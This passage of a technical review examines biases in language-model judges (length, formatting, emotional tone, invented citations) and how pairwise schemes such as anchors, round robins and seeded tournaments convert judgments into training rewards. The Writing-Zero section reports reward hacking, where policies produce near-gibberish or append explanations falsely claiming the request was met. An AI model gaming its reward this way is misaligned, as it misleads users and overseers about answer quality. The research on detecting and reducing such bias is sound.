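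| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% | 39.7% | 22.3% | 28.2% | 35.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama, 8B) | 15.5% | 20.4% | 13.7% | 4.7% | 3.6% | 11.4% |

The figures are bias sensitivity rates, and the last column is each judge's average across the bias types that apply to it. Scalar models score each answer alone, so the position and context tests don't apply to them. Prometheus, one of the models fine-tuned for judging, has the highest overall rate, at 42.4%.

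Accuracy on unaltered pairs is a poor predictor of these rates. The Skywork model in the table and another reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B both chose the better answer in about 83% of those pairs, but their rates were 11.4% and 23.3% respectively. A developer who chose a training judge by accuracy alone would miss this difference.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that reasoning before the verdict reduces bias, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini all did well. But Kimi K2, which has no extended reasoning, scores within 0.1 points of o4-mini. The strong judges also differ from the weak ones in size and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

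Zhou and colleagues found that the released K2 model was sensitive to length, formatting and sycophancy in about 12 to 13% of the cases it initially judged correctly. Some of that is chance, and they did not test K2 as a critic with Moonshot's rubrics, but these preferences could affect its rankings when it weighs a rubric against its "internal priors".

### What changed in the judges of 2026

CALM adds most of its features to the worse answer. This exposes judges biased towards a feature, but a judge biased against it will appear robust or even become more accurate. Lukassen and colleagues therefore added citations, padding and emotional tone to either the better or the worse answer. They tested five judges from 2026, namely Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Qwen3.8-27B, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol. They also tested two judges from CALM's time, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The table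 shows how often the judges chose the better answer.

| Judge and added feature | Before | Feature on the worse answer | Feature on the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median 2026 judge, emotional tone | 97% | 99% | 30% |
| Median 2026 judge, invented citation | 67% | 89% | 31% |
| Median 2026 judge, padding | 97% | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, emotional tone | 87% | 82% | 71% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, invented citation | 59% | 47% | 65% |
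| GPT-3.5 Turbo, padding | 86% | 72% | 95% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo tends to favour padded answers and answers with citations. The five 2026 judges reject them, although their prompt includes an instruction to ignore length. When the better answer was padded, each judge changed 10 to 19 more verdicts per hundred than expected by chance. Emotional tone changed 29 to 38 per hundred beyond chance, even though about half of those prompts had the tone on the worse answer, where it changed almost no verdicts.

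Not all of this is bias. The citations are invented and some are implausible, so a judge may be right to distrust an answer that contains one. In the tone test, both answers to a maths or science question are correct, and the "better" one is only clearer and more coherent. One angry rewrite opens with a question about whether the answer has to be spelled out for the user, and many readers would prefer the calm but clumsier answer to that. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that the rewrites may have reduced clarity, and that isolating the effect of tone would require versions with clarity held fixed. They also found that some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict and others almost none, so certain rewrites may have altered more than the tone.

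Model judges of the same period clearly differed in how they treated length, so the older finding that they prefer long answers is no longer a safe generalisation. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared answers with expanded versions about 2.8 times as long. Its bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer version minus the share in which it chose the shorter. The score was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. With only 50 pairs, the last two scores are hard to distinguish from zero.

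The judges were more consistent about formatting. When Soumik gave them the same content in markdown (headings, lists and bold type) and in plain prose, four of the five strongly preferred markdown, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. The fifth, GPT-4o, scored +0.10. CALM has no formatting test, so we can't tell from Lukassen and colleagues' results whether this preference has also reversed in the judges of 2026.

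### Where the preferences come from

One proposed cause is the judges' training data. People may prefer longer answers because they often contain more information, and a model trained on those choices may learn to favour length itself. *JudgeProfile* (2026) reports that judges' preferences are positively associated with formatting, enthusiasm, assertiveness and verbosity, as well as with depth and specificity. The association is weaker for verbosity than for depth. These features can occur together, so the associations don't show which ones judges respond to.

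Labels can also be wrong in a way that favours length. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) discusses a question whose correct answer is "no". In the reference labels, that answer scores 2 and a jumble of unrelated text scores 4. A model trained on labels like these could learn to favour length, but a single case doesn't show how common such errors are.

An experiment by Zhou and colleagues is better evidence that training data matter. They trained a scalar judge from Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary preference pairs, then repeated the training with the same objective but added pairs in which the worse answer had the attractive style. The extra pairs lowered the bias sensitivity rate from 33.3% to 14.4%, while accuracy on unaltered pairs fell only from 77.0% to 75.9%. So the relation between style and quality in the training pairs affects how strongly a judge responds to style.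 The experiment doesn't establish that human labels created the original bias. Training on ordinary pairs alone lowered the rate from 26.9% to 20.7% in a judge that writes out its reasoning.

A second explanation is that style is an easy cue to use when quality is hard to check. Suppose the longer answer is better in 60% of the pairs a judge has learned from. When the judge can't identify the better of two answers, choosing the longer one will be right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing at random. Length would therefore be a useful cue even for a judge that can also recognise quality.

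If this explanation is right, close decisions should be easier to change than clear ones. Lukassen and colleagues tested this on typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted verdict instead of writing text. Across most of the tests, 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6 changed, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. The exceptions were an emotional tone or a citation on the better answer, which also reversed confident verdicts. The result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since any small influence will change close decisions more easily than clear ones.

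The same probabilities show that counting only changed verdicts can understate the problem. In the tests of tone, citations, position and majority opinion, the median model kept its verdict but moved its probability by more than 0.10 on roughly a fifth of the prompts. If a developer used the probability as a reward, these shifts would affect training even though no verdict had changed.

*MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) provides more direct evidence that some judges neglect the check. On a scale of 1 to 10, judges scored answers to questions about images. They then scored the answers with both the question and the image removed, so there was nothing to check them against. Gemini 3 Pro lowered its scores by 99% of the possible amount on average, and GPT-5.1 by only 20%. Because the lowest possible score is 1, a 20% reduction lowers a 9 to 7.4. GPT-5.1 may have scored the answers as if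 a suitable question existed, but most of its score must then have depended on how plausible the answer looked. The test doesn't identify which features made the answers look plausible.

The judge's instructions may also leave "better" undefined. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) advises against asking only which response is better and recommends named criteria such as accuracy, completeness and conciseness. The advice is sensible, but it isn't evidence that named criteria reduce style bias. When Soumik combined a five-criterion rubric with step-by-step reasoning and a second comparison with the answers in reverse order, Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences rose by 11.5 percentage points. However, the design doesn't isolate the rubric's effect, and agreement with people doesn't measure bias.

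In one format, Lukassen and colleagues had their typed decision models answer six separate questions, on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and averaged the results. All eight models were still biased by emotional tone. Each model's average excess differed by at most 4.1 points between this format and the two single-question formats. So splitting "better" into familiar criteria did little to reduce the bias in these models. Adding criteria that address style directly, as Moonshot did, might help more, because "depth" and "level of detail" can themselves favour long answers.

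Pan and colleagues treat length bias as a symptom of optimising a stand-in for quality. That explains how a policy learns to exploit a judge's preference, but not why the judge has it. The best-supported causal claim about the judge is narrow and comes from Zhou and colleagues' experiment, which found that changing how style relates to quality in the judge's training pairs changes how sensitive it is to style. Judges may have learned their preferences from human taste, or may use style because checking answers is difficult, but both explanations remain plausible conjecture.

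### Training a judge to disregard style

Zhou and colleagues used extra pairs of answers to train less biased judges. For each ordinary pair, GPT-4o wrote further answers that contained subtle errors but had an attractive feature, such as a confident tone or an impressive citation. GPT-4o then checked that the original good answer was still better, and the researchers discarded 11.9% of the new answers.

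Qwen2.5-7B was first trained to imitate GPT-4o's reasoning on 100 examples of each bias type. It was then trained with GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and a penalty of 0.5 for output in the wrong format. Its bias sensitivity rate fell from 26.9% to 10.8%. The same procedure without the extra pairs reached 20.7%, so about 6 of the 16 percentage points came from general practice in judging and the other 10 came from the pairs. For a scalar judge built on Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell from 31.2% with ordinary training to 9.3%, partly because of a different training objective.

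Including style pairs in the training made the reasoning judge slightly worse on all four general tests of judging, by between 0.7 and 3.7 points. Adding more style pairs did not reduce bias further. When there were as many style pairs as ordinary pairs, the judge's agreement with the reference labels on one of those tests fell from 60.7% to 53.2%.

The trained reasoning judge chose the better answer in 72.1% of the original pairs and in 77.4% of the pairs with added style. If it had only learned to ignore style, the two figures should be similar. But the attractive style was always on the worse answer, in both training and testing, so a judge could do well by treating a citation or a confident tone as a sign of a bad answer. Such a judge would be biased against these styles, and this benchmark would count that as an improvement. The filtering of the test pairs may explain part of the difference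 between the two figures.

Adding a feature such as a compliment or citation to the better answer would show whether a judge ignores that feature or penalises it. Lukassen and colleagues ran this test on judges they had not trained. The difference matters when the judge is used to train a policy. The policy gains no reward from adding or removing compliments if the judge ignores them, but if the judge has learned to penalise every citation, the policy can raise its reward by removing useful references.

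### When readers share the preference

Style can be part of quality. Numbered steps make instructions for assembling a shelf easier to follow, and a sympathetic sentence may help someone whose father is ill. If readers prefer these features for good reasons, a judge that favours them for the same reasons is not biased. Calling every effect of style a bias would assume that only the information in an answer matters.

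Zhou and colleagues' human check doesn't answer this objection, because they told the annotators to ignore the added feature when choosing between answers. The check supports the claim that the rest of the content kept its quality, but it can't show whether readers would value the new style.

Soumik had two annotators compare 30 pairs in markdown and plain prose, and they chose markdown 57% of the time on average. Four of the five model judges chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs, and GPT-4o chose it in 53%. Soumik concludes that the strong preference for markdown is bias and doesn't reflect better readability. But the human sample is small, and even if all 60 choices were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 44% to 70%. The gap between the annotators and a judge is therefore convincing at 97% but much less so at 73%.

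A judge can favour the same style as human readers but favour it too strongly. Suppose that on every pair, 57% of readers would choose the markdown answer. If a win earns +1 and a loss −1, markdown would earn an average reward of 0.57 − 0.43 = 0.14 from these readers. A judge that chose markdown 97% of the time would give it 0.94, almost seven times as much. Even a judge that always picked the majority's choice would exaggerate the preference, because it would choose markdown every time even though 43% of readers disagree.

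To separate taste from bias, a test therefore needs readers to choose between the answers in the same altered pairs, and enough readers to estimate how strong their preference is. The altered feature should appear on the better answer as often as on the worse one, and someone must check that adding it hasn't changed the content. Zhou and colleagues discarded one pair because the rewriting model, asked only to improve the formatting of a reply to "I want to argue with you", had produced a useful guide to debating.

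The test also needs pairs in which the suspected feature actually improves the answer. Soumik included 25 pairs in which one answer was complete and the other cut short, so a judge that always preferred the shorter answer would fail. All five judges chose the complete answer in at least 88% of these pairs, including the two judges that didn't favour mere expansion.

Finally, the readers should resemble the people who will use the answers. Two annotators comparing formats can't establish how much sympathy a worried daughter wants, and someone with the same job offer but no illness in the family may want a different amount.

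## How comparisons between pairs of answers become a reward

When a judge grades answers one at a time, the reward is only useful if a seven out of ten means the same thing each time. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Rubric System* that this requires consistent scores across prompts, criteria and separate calls to the judge. Asking the judge which of two answers is better removes the need for a scale, but the training algorithm still needs a number for each answer. The way it calculates that number changes how much the judge's bias affects the reward.

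### Why absolute scores bunch together

In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to plan trips and write research reports using search tools. They argue that as a policy improves, its rollouts for one prompt become more alike, and a judge that scores each one separately gives nearly all of them scores in a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 0.9 out of 1. When they graded the same rollouts repeatedly for one example prompt, a single rollout's score varied between rounds about as much as the scores of different rollouts varied within a round.

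GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group, so tiny gaps between rewards can affect training as much as large ones, even if they are only noise. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes the same problem in models that generate images and calls it "illusory advantage". Nearly identical images receive nearly identical scores, and the policy over-optimises for meaningless differences in score.

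### What subtraction removes and what it leaves

The Bradley–Terry model, which developers use to fit scalar reward models, also describes a judge that compares. If answers i and j have scores s_i and s_j, then

P(i beats j) = sigmoid(s_i − s_j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. One can also work backwards from the judge's probability P to the difference in scores, as Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) do in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*:

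s_i − s_j = ln( P / (1 − P) ).

If A beats B and B beats C, both with probability 75%, each lead is ln 3, or about 1.1. The model then predicts that A leads C by 2.2 and so beats it with probability 90%.

To see what happens to a bias, split the judge's score for answer y to prompt x into quality q, style bias b and leniency c:

s(x, y) = q(y) + b(y) + c(x).

The leniency c(x) is the same for every answer to the prompt. A judge might, for example, be generous to all replies to the woman with the job offer because her father is ill. Subtracting the scores of two answers to her question gives

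s_i − s_j = [q(y_i) − q(y_j)] + [b(y_i) − b(y_j)].

Comparing two answers cancels the judge's leniency, but its style bias cancels only when both answers have the favoured feature to the same degree. For example, if both answers open with a compliment, the compliment doesn't affect the comparison, but if only one does, that answer gets the full bonus.

Pointwise GRPO already removes c(x) by subtracting the group's mean, so leniency towards a prompt is not a reason to prefer comparisons.

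Comparing answers may reduce noise when the judge's strictness varies between calls. A pointwise judge grades each answer in a separate call, which adds a different error u_i to each score, and subtracting the group mean doesn't remove the differences between these errors. When the judge compares two answers in one call, any strictness that applies to both cancels, but some noise remains because the judge can still make mistakes about either answer. This cancellation gives no reason to expect style to influence the judge less in comparisons than in pointwise grading.

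### Four answers and one favoured style

Turning scores into wins can change the effect of a bias, as in this example with four replies to the job question. The judge adds 0.25 to reply C for its formatting and 0.2 to every reply because of a leniency bias. It makes no random errors, so the reply with the higher score in each pair always wins.

| Reply | Quality | Style bonus | Judge's score | Comparisons won | Win rate |
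|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0 | 0.90 | 2 of 3 | 2/3 |
| B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.80 | 1 of 3 | 1/3 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| D | 0.4 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 of 3 | 0 |

C comes first under both methods, although it is only the third-best reply. It leads A by 0.05 in the judge's scores, or 14% of the range from the worst score to the best. Its lead in win rates is a third of their range.

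Without the style bonus, the advantages GRPO uses in its update would be +1.34 for A, +0.45 for B, −0.45 for C and −1.34 for D, whether computed from scores or win rates. With the bonus, C's advantage is +1.03 from scores and +1.34 from win rates, while A's falls to +0.65 and +0.45. Using win rates instead of scores therefore widens C's undeserved lead over A from 0.38 to 0.89.

Ranking discards the margins between scores, so it removes a bias too small to change any verdict and magnifies one just large enough to change some. With a smaller bonus of 0.05, C would still lose to B, so the order would be correct and the win rates would be unaffected by the bias, although the scores would still favour C slightly. A very large bonus would also do less harm in a ranking than in the scores, because C can't win more than three comparisons.

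The reward reflects the margins between replies if it uses probabilities instead of wins. A judge that followed the Bradley–Terry formula with exactly these scores would prefer C to A only 51% of the time. Averaging these probabilities over each reply's three comparisons returns C's lead to 14% of the range. If the judge were twenty times as sensitive to differences in score, the lead would be 20%, because a more decisive judge's probabilities are closer to plain wins.

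*HumorGen* (2026), a study of training models to write jokes, first calculated advantages from Elo ratings, which express strength in comparisons on a numerical scale, because replacing ratings with ranks would lose information about how strong a preference was. But a few high ratings skewed the distribution and left the median advantage at −0.48, so the study also tried ranks, which moved the median to zero.

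Pointwise GRPO also discards margins when a group has only two answers. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that dividing by the standard deviation then keeps only the sign of the difference between the two scores. Scores of 0.95 and 0.90 become +1 and −1, as do 0.95 and 0.10. In larger groups, the division adds a distortion that doesn't shrink steadily with group size, and the paper's own method omits the division.

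Ranking also has a weakness when answers are equally good. A judge that can't tell eight answers apart has to guess their order, and a strict ranking still spreads their scores evenly from 0 to 1. This removes the narrow band of scores that Zhang and colleagues complain of, but the reward is still noise. Comparing answers helps only if the judge detects differences side by side that it misses when grading them separately.

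### Comparing every pair

In a round robin the judge compares every answer with every other. For K answers, this takes K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, and each answer's reward is its win rate:

r_i = (number of comparisons that answer i wins) / (K − 1).

A group of 16 answers requires 120 comparisons, each of which may involve a long written critique, and having the judge read every pair in both orders doubles the number to 240. Zhang and colleagues consider the round robin too computationally demanding for training agents with long rollouts, and use it mainly as a standard for evaluating less demanding schemes.

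Judging each answer in 15 comparisons reduces the effect of random errors. One wrong verdict changes an answer's reward by only 1/15, and errors in different comparisons partly cancel. Consistent errors don't cancel, so if the judge always prefers the one answer with headings, that answer wins all 15 of its comparisons, and the extra verdicts only make the biased result more certain.

The round robin also handles cyclic preferences sensibly. When three answers form a cycle, each gets one win from it, so they tie unless other comparisons separate them. *Kimi K2* gives no rule for cycles, and win rates would provide one. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) applies the same principle to tasks that don't involve language. It rewards each attempt at a task by its average preference against a queue of other attempts (1,000 in one experiment), and includes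 tests with cyclic preferences.

Xu and colleagues measured how often judges produce cycles. They took answers from three models to the same instruction and had GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-3.5 Turbo compare all three pairs. With GPT-4 Turbo, 4.0% of the triples formed a cycle when the models differed clearly in quality, and 8.5% did when all three were close. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate was 21 to 23% in both cases. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce a cycle in 25% of triples, so GPT-3.5 Turbo was barely more consistent than chance. The researchers suggest that it couldn't distinguish the answers' quality and relied on its biases instead.

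Both judges are old, and current ones may do better. But rollouts from a single policy probably resemble each other more than answers from three different models do, which makes the 8.5% more relevant than the 4.0%. At 8.5%, about 47 of the 560 triples in a group of 16 would be cycles. Rewording the instructions may not help much, since *ELSPR* (2025) says an earlier attempt with six prompt templates had limited success.

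Xu and colleagues recommend fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the results of a round robin. When they ranked 20 models this way, the rank correlation with human votes rose from 95.0% to 96.4%. The benefit would be smaller within one group of rollouts. If the judge compares each pair once, the fitted scores rank the answers in the same order as their win counts and change only the spacing between them. An answer that wins every comparison has no finite score, so the developer would have to impose a limit.

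### One anchor for the whole group

Comparing all the answers with a single anchor answer takes much less compute. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization. The policy writes 16 answers, the algorithm picks one at random as the anchor, and the judge compares the other 15 with it. An answer that beats the anchor gets +1, and any other gets −1. The algorithm uses these rewards directly as advantages, without subtracting a mean or dividing by a standard deviation.

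In the four-reply example, the result depends heavily on the draw:

| Anchor | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C | Reward of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | anchor | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| B | +1 | anchor | +1 | −1 |
| C | −1 | −1 | anchor | −1 |
| D | +1 | +1 | +1 | anchor |

Averaging each answer's reward over the draws in which it is not the anchor gives A 1/3, B −1/3, C +1 and D −1. This average is always 2w_i − 1, where w_i is the answer's round-robin win rate. So the random anchor gives on average the same ranking as the round robin, including C's undeserved first place, with an eighth as many comparisons for 16 answers. The rewards are noisier, however, because each depends on one verdict instead of 15, and a single error turns −1 into +1.

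Cycles in the judge's preferences also add noise to the reward. Suppose the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If A is the anchor, the answer that the others are compared against, then C is rewarded and B is penalised. If B is the anchor, A is rewarded and C is penalised. These rewards cancel over many draws of the anchor, but within one group the algorithm can't detect that the verdicts are inconsistent.

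An unusually good or bad anchor makes the comparisons less informative. When C is the anchor in the example, A and D receive the same reward, although A is much better. Jia and colleagues also worry that an anchor may have a superficial feature to which the judge is overly sensitive. Nearly all the verdicts would then be the same, and the policy may learn to copy that feature. Their algorithm therefore discards a group when the absolute value of the sum of its rewards exceeds 60% of the group's size. In a group of 16, that means 13 or more rewards with the same sign.

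If the judge is consistent, the filter would discard about four groups in ten, because the three or four best answers and the three worst would each be too extreme to serve as the anchor. Each usable group would therefore take about 25 comparisons instead of 15. With a noisier judge, the filter would discard fewer groups, but only because the judge's verdicts contain less information.

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) ranked 22 models on 750 prompts, comparing them against a different anchor model each time, and then compared each ranking with one built from all possible pairs. The strongest and weakest models made the worst anchors. OpenAI's o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the prompts, so those comparisons couldn't show how the other models differed. The ranking with o3 as the anchor had a correlation of 0.82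 with the full ranking, compared with 0.96 for the mid-level Gemma 3 27B. The study ranked models over many prompts, but the same arithmetic applies to answers in a group of rollouts. Comparisons with an anchor can only separate two answers if one beats the anchor and the other doesn't, which happens most often when the anchor is of middling quality.

An anchor can also come from outside the group. Jia and colleagues considered using the best answer from an earlier round but rejected the idea, since the policy would soon outgrow it. An answer from a stronger model lasts longer. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o's answers as anchors for one of the baselines in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*. All the baselines below had the same training judge, and the scores are averages over benchmarks of chat and creative writing:

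| Source of the reward | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Grade from 1 to 10 | 35.8 | 63.0 |
| Comparison with GPT-4o's answer | 39.9 | 67.0 |
| Grade from 1 to 10 with a rubric for the prompt | 40.1 | 67.1 |

Comparing answers worked better than grading them without a rubric, but grading with a rubric worked slightly better still. Much of the gain from comparison may have come from showing the judge a strong answer, since Gunjal and colleagues found that a reference answer helped even a judge that was grading. GPT-4o scored the benchmarks, and it may have favoured policies that had learned to compete with its own answers.

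A biased judge can also push the policy further over time with a random anchor than with a fixed one. If the judge prefers longer answers, the policy can beat a fixed anchor by writing somewhat more, and once every rollout does so, extra length earns no further reward. When the anchor is a random rollout from the current policy, the longest rollout still wins, however long they have all become.

### Tournaments

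Single elimination, as in a tennis tournament, needs 15 comparisons for 16 answers. The judge compares the answers in pairs, the loser of each pair drops out, and the winners meet until one remains. Zhang and colleagues convert an answer's final rank, from 0 for the best to N − 1 for the worst, into the reward

r_i = 1 − rank_i / (N − 1)

and then apply GRPO's usual normalisation. *ArenaFlow* (2026), a later method for training agents, uses the same formula.

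The rewards depend heavily on the draw. If A meets C in the first round of the four-reply example, A loses, B beats D, and B finishes second behind C. A, the best reply, then gets a reward of 1/3, while B gets 2/3, so C's style bonus keeps A out of second place as well as first. Under the other two possible draws, A reaches the final.

Random errors also do more damage in a knockout than in a round robin. If the judge is right in nine comparisons out of ten, the best of 16 answers wins all four rounds only 66% of the time. Losing its first comparison lowers its reward from 1 to at most 0.47, while the same mistake in a round robin lowers it by 0.07. Cycles make the winner depend on the draw. If A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D, each of the three possible draws produces a different winner, and the result doesn't show that the judgments were inconsistent.

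Zhang and colleagues try to reduce the influence of the draw by seeding, which keeps strong answers apart in the early rounds. One of the rollouts, the anchor, is the policy's answer at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable next token. The judge compares each of the other rollouts with the anchor and scores both. The scores determine the seeds, and the best seed then meets the worst. Seeding and elimination together take 2N − 2 comparisons, or 30 for a group of 16.

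Seeding partly brings back the problem that comparisons were meant to fix, because an answer can still get a lower seed if the judge was strict in that call. The algorithm sorts the rollouts by scores from separate calls and doesn't subtract the anchor's score from the same call. Average scores also decide the order of answers eliminated in the same round. However, a wrong seed does less harm than a wrong reward because later comparisons can correct it.

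The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter policy under each scheme, using groups of eight answers, and measured how often its travel plans beat those of strong commercial models. They also tried double elimination, in which an answer drops out after two defeats, and a Swiss system, which pairs answers with equal records for a fixed number of rounds.

| Scheme | Comparisons for 8 answers | Comparisons for 16 answers | Average win rate after training |
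|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | – | 16.4% |
| Anchor | 7 | 15 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | 12 | 32 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 30 | 32.5% |
| Round robin | 28 | 120 | 32.9% |

The seeded tournament nearly matched the round robin with half the compute, and the saving grows with group size. The test used only 250 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about three percentage points. All five schemes clearly improved the policy, but their ranking is uncertain.

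With groups of 16, the seeded tournament reached 41.8%, whereas GRPO with pointwise grades from the same judge model stayed at 16.4%. Comparison may not explain the whole gap, because the pointwise judge received only the final answer, while the comparing judge also received the policy's reasoning and tool use. On writing tasks, which involve no tools, the tournament still did better, averaging 80.3 on three benchmarks against 73.6. Qwen3-Max, the training judge, was also one of the two judges that measured the win rates for the travel plans. Human evaluations agreed with the model judges' verdicts in 73.9% of cases, which makes it less likely that the policy had merely learned Qwen3-Max's preferences.

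### Writing-Zero against a scalar reward model

*Writing-Zero* tests the random anchor on creative writing, mostly in Chinese. Jia and colleagues first trained a generative judge with a variant of Self-Principled Critique Tuning in which the judge always sees two answers and scores each from 0 to 10. They trained it on about 10,000 pairs with known preferences and gave it a smaller reward for a correct verdict when its two scores were less than two points apart. This encourages wide margins, although the policy's reward later depends only on which score is higher.

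The judge picked the preferred answer in only 57.5% and 54.8% of pairs on two sets of writing preferences, compared with 64.7% and 62.8% for the team's scalar reward model, which was trained on 200,000 pairs. Jia and colleagues had to stop training the judge early because their algorithm skips prompts that the judge always gets right or always gets wrong, and by the end these made up more than 95% of the prompts.

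They then trained two starting models: the plain pre-trained Qwen3-32B, and Writing-SFT, which had already been trained on example answers. They trained each model once with the scalar reward model and GRPO, and once with the comparing judge and a random anchor. They evaluated the results with an additional scalar model, fitted to human preferences on the team's own test requests, and with WritingBench, a public benchmark.

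| Policy | WritingBench | Team's own test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Qwen3-32B, scalar reward | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Qwen3-32B, comparisons (Writing-Zero) | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Writing-SFT before training | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| Writing-SFT, scalar reward | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| Writing-SFT, comparisons (Writing-R1) | 8.68 | 3.93 |

Which reward scores higher depends on the test. Jia and colleagues regard the 8.87 as inflated by reward hacking, because early in training that policy's answers had degenerated into largely unreadable text. If so, WritingBench gave a high score to gibberish, which is a good reason to distrust it here. Jia and colleagues don't raise the same objection to the 8.77, which is also higher than the corresponding score for comparisons.

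Human readers compared answers to 166 requests from Writing-SFT and the policies trained from it. They preferred Writing-R1 47 times and Writing-SFT 13 times, with 106 ties, which is convincing evidence that the training helped. When they compared Writing-R1 with the policy trained on a scalar reward, they preferred Writing-R1 28 times and the other policy 18 times, with 120 ties. Two equally good policies would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time, so the human evidence that comparisons work better than scalar rewards is weak.

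The clearest difference is in two forms of reward hacking. Jia and colleagues observe that scalar reward models favour long answers and answers that end by explaining how well they meet the request, even when they don't. They measured both in the policies trained from the plain Qwen3-32B:

| Policy | Average length | Average length of redundant explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward | 1,872 | 417 |
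| Comparisons (Writing-Zero) | 1,292 | 58 |
| Writing-SFT, for reference | 1,251 | 125 |

Redundant explanation makes up 22% of the average answer under the scalar reward and 4% under comparisons. It accounts for more than half of the difference in total length. These figures are stronger evidence than the benchmark scores because they don't depend on a judge's preference for either policy.

But they don't isolate the effect of comparison, because the two training methods differed in more than whether the judge saw one answer or two. They also differed in the judge's output, training data and instructions, and in the optimiser. The comparing judge's instructions included a relevance criterion that penalises unnecessary information, which alone might discourage redundant explanations. To separate the causes, the researchers could have had the same generative judge grade answers one at a time,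 or used the scalar model's scores only to decide which answer beats the anchor.

The printed examples from the Writing-SFT policies show that comparisons did not eliminate the habit of commenting on one's own answer. When a user asks for a message to a friend who has just gone through a break-up, the policy trained with the scalar reward adds an analysis of its own metaphors and praises the message's emotional intelligence, while Writing-R1 writes only the message. When another user asks for a farewell card for a cat of 15 years, the scalar policy writes four versions and a four-point explanation of its design, and Writing-R1 writes one version and a five-point explanation. The cancellation above suggests how the habit can survive training. If every rollout for the cat's card ends with such a list, the list contributes zero to b(y_i) − b(y_j) in every pair, so no comparison rewards leaving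 it out.

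## Whether pairwise comparison reduces judge bias

Subtracting one answer's score from another's removes a judge's leniency but not its preference for headings or compliments. Experiments suggest that style sways a judge to a different degree when it compares two answers than when it grades them separately, but they disagree on whether comparison helps. At Alibaba, a judge that compared answers agreed with human preferences more often than one that graded them separately. In two academic studies, comparing answers made judges easier to mislead with an attractive style.

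### Criteria written from the differences

Alibaba's Open Rubric System, from February 2026, makes the most detailed case for pairwise comparison. Jia and colleagues use an ordinary language model as the judge, without training it to judge. All the standards are in a text they call the meta-rubric, which the judge uses to write a rubric for each case. It covers aims such as accuracy, brevity and empathy, and the kinds of failure that should decide a comparison on their own.

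The judge first analyses the request and notes what an answer must not get wrong. It then lists the one to five differences between the two answers that matter most. The prompt tells it not to begin by imagining a good answer. From these differences it writes a set of weighted criteria, and it gives each criterion k a score v_k from −2 (the first answer is much worse) to 2 (much better). A program outside the judge then averages the scores, using the weights w_k:

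s = (sum of w_k · v_k) / (sum of w_k).

Suppose the judge compares the three-sentence reply about the job offer with the six-paragraph reply under headings. It might write three criteria: recommending a course of action (weight 3), sympathy (weight 2) and coverage of the considerations (weight 1). If the short reply scores 2, −1 and −1, then s = (6 − 2 − 1) / 6 = 0.5, and the short reply wins. Under the printed prompt, violations of safety, facts or explicit instructions score 100 or −100 instead, so they outweigh everything else.

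In training, the system compares each rollout with an anchor answer and adds a term for constraints that can be checked on one answer alone:

R = s + γ · (sum of checks),

where each check gives +1 if the answer meets the constraint and −1 if it doesn't, and γ sets how much the checks count. If the woman had asked for fewer than 100 words and γ were 0.5, the short reply would earn 1.0. The same reply padded to 120 words would earn at most 0.0, unless the padding also improved its score against the anchor.

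Averaging outside the judge prevents it from marking an answer as failing the important criteria and then choosing that answer anyway. But the judge still writes the criteria and sets their weights after seeing both answers. If it already prefers the one with headings, it can add a heavily weighted criterion for clear structure. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may form such preferences and that their design can't fully prevent this. Criteria drawn from differences between the answers also tend to miss faults that both share, such as failing to ask how much notice the woman must give.

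### What the ablations measure

Jia and colleagues tested the system on four benchmarks of answers with known preferences, then tested it again with parts removed. Every row below uses Qwen3-235B as the judge.

| Version | RewardBench v2 | PPE, Chinese part | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, pairwise | 90.7 | 82.3 | 93.0 | 91.6 | 89.4 |
| Without listing differences first | 88.9 | 80.6 | 91.8 | 88.5 | 87.5 |
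| Criteria written from the prompt alone | 86.2 | 75.5 | – | – | – |
| First draft of the meta-rubric | 85.4 | 74.6 | – | – | – |
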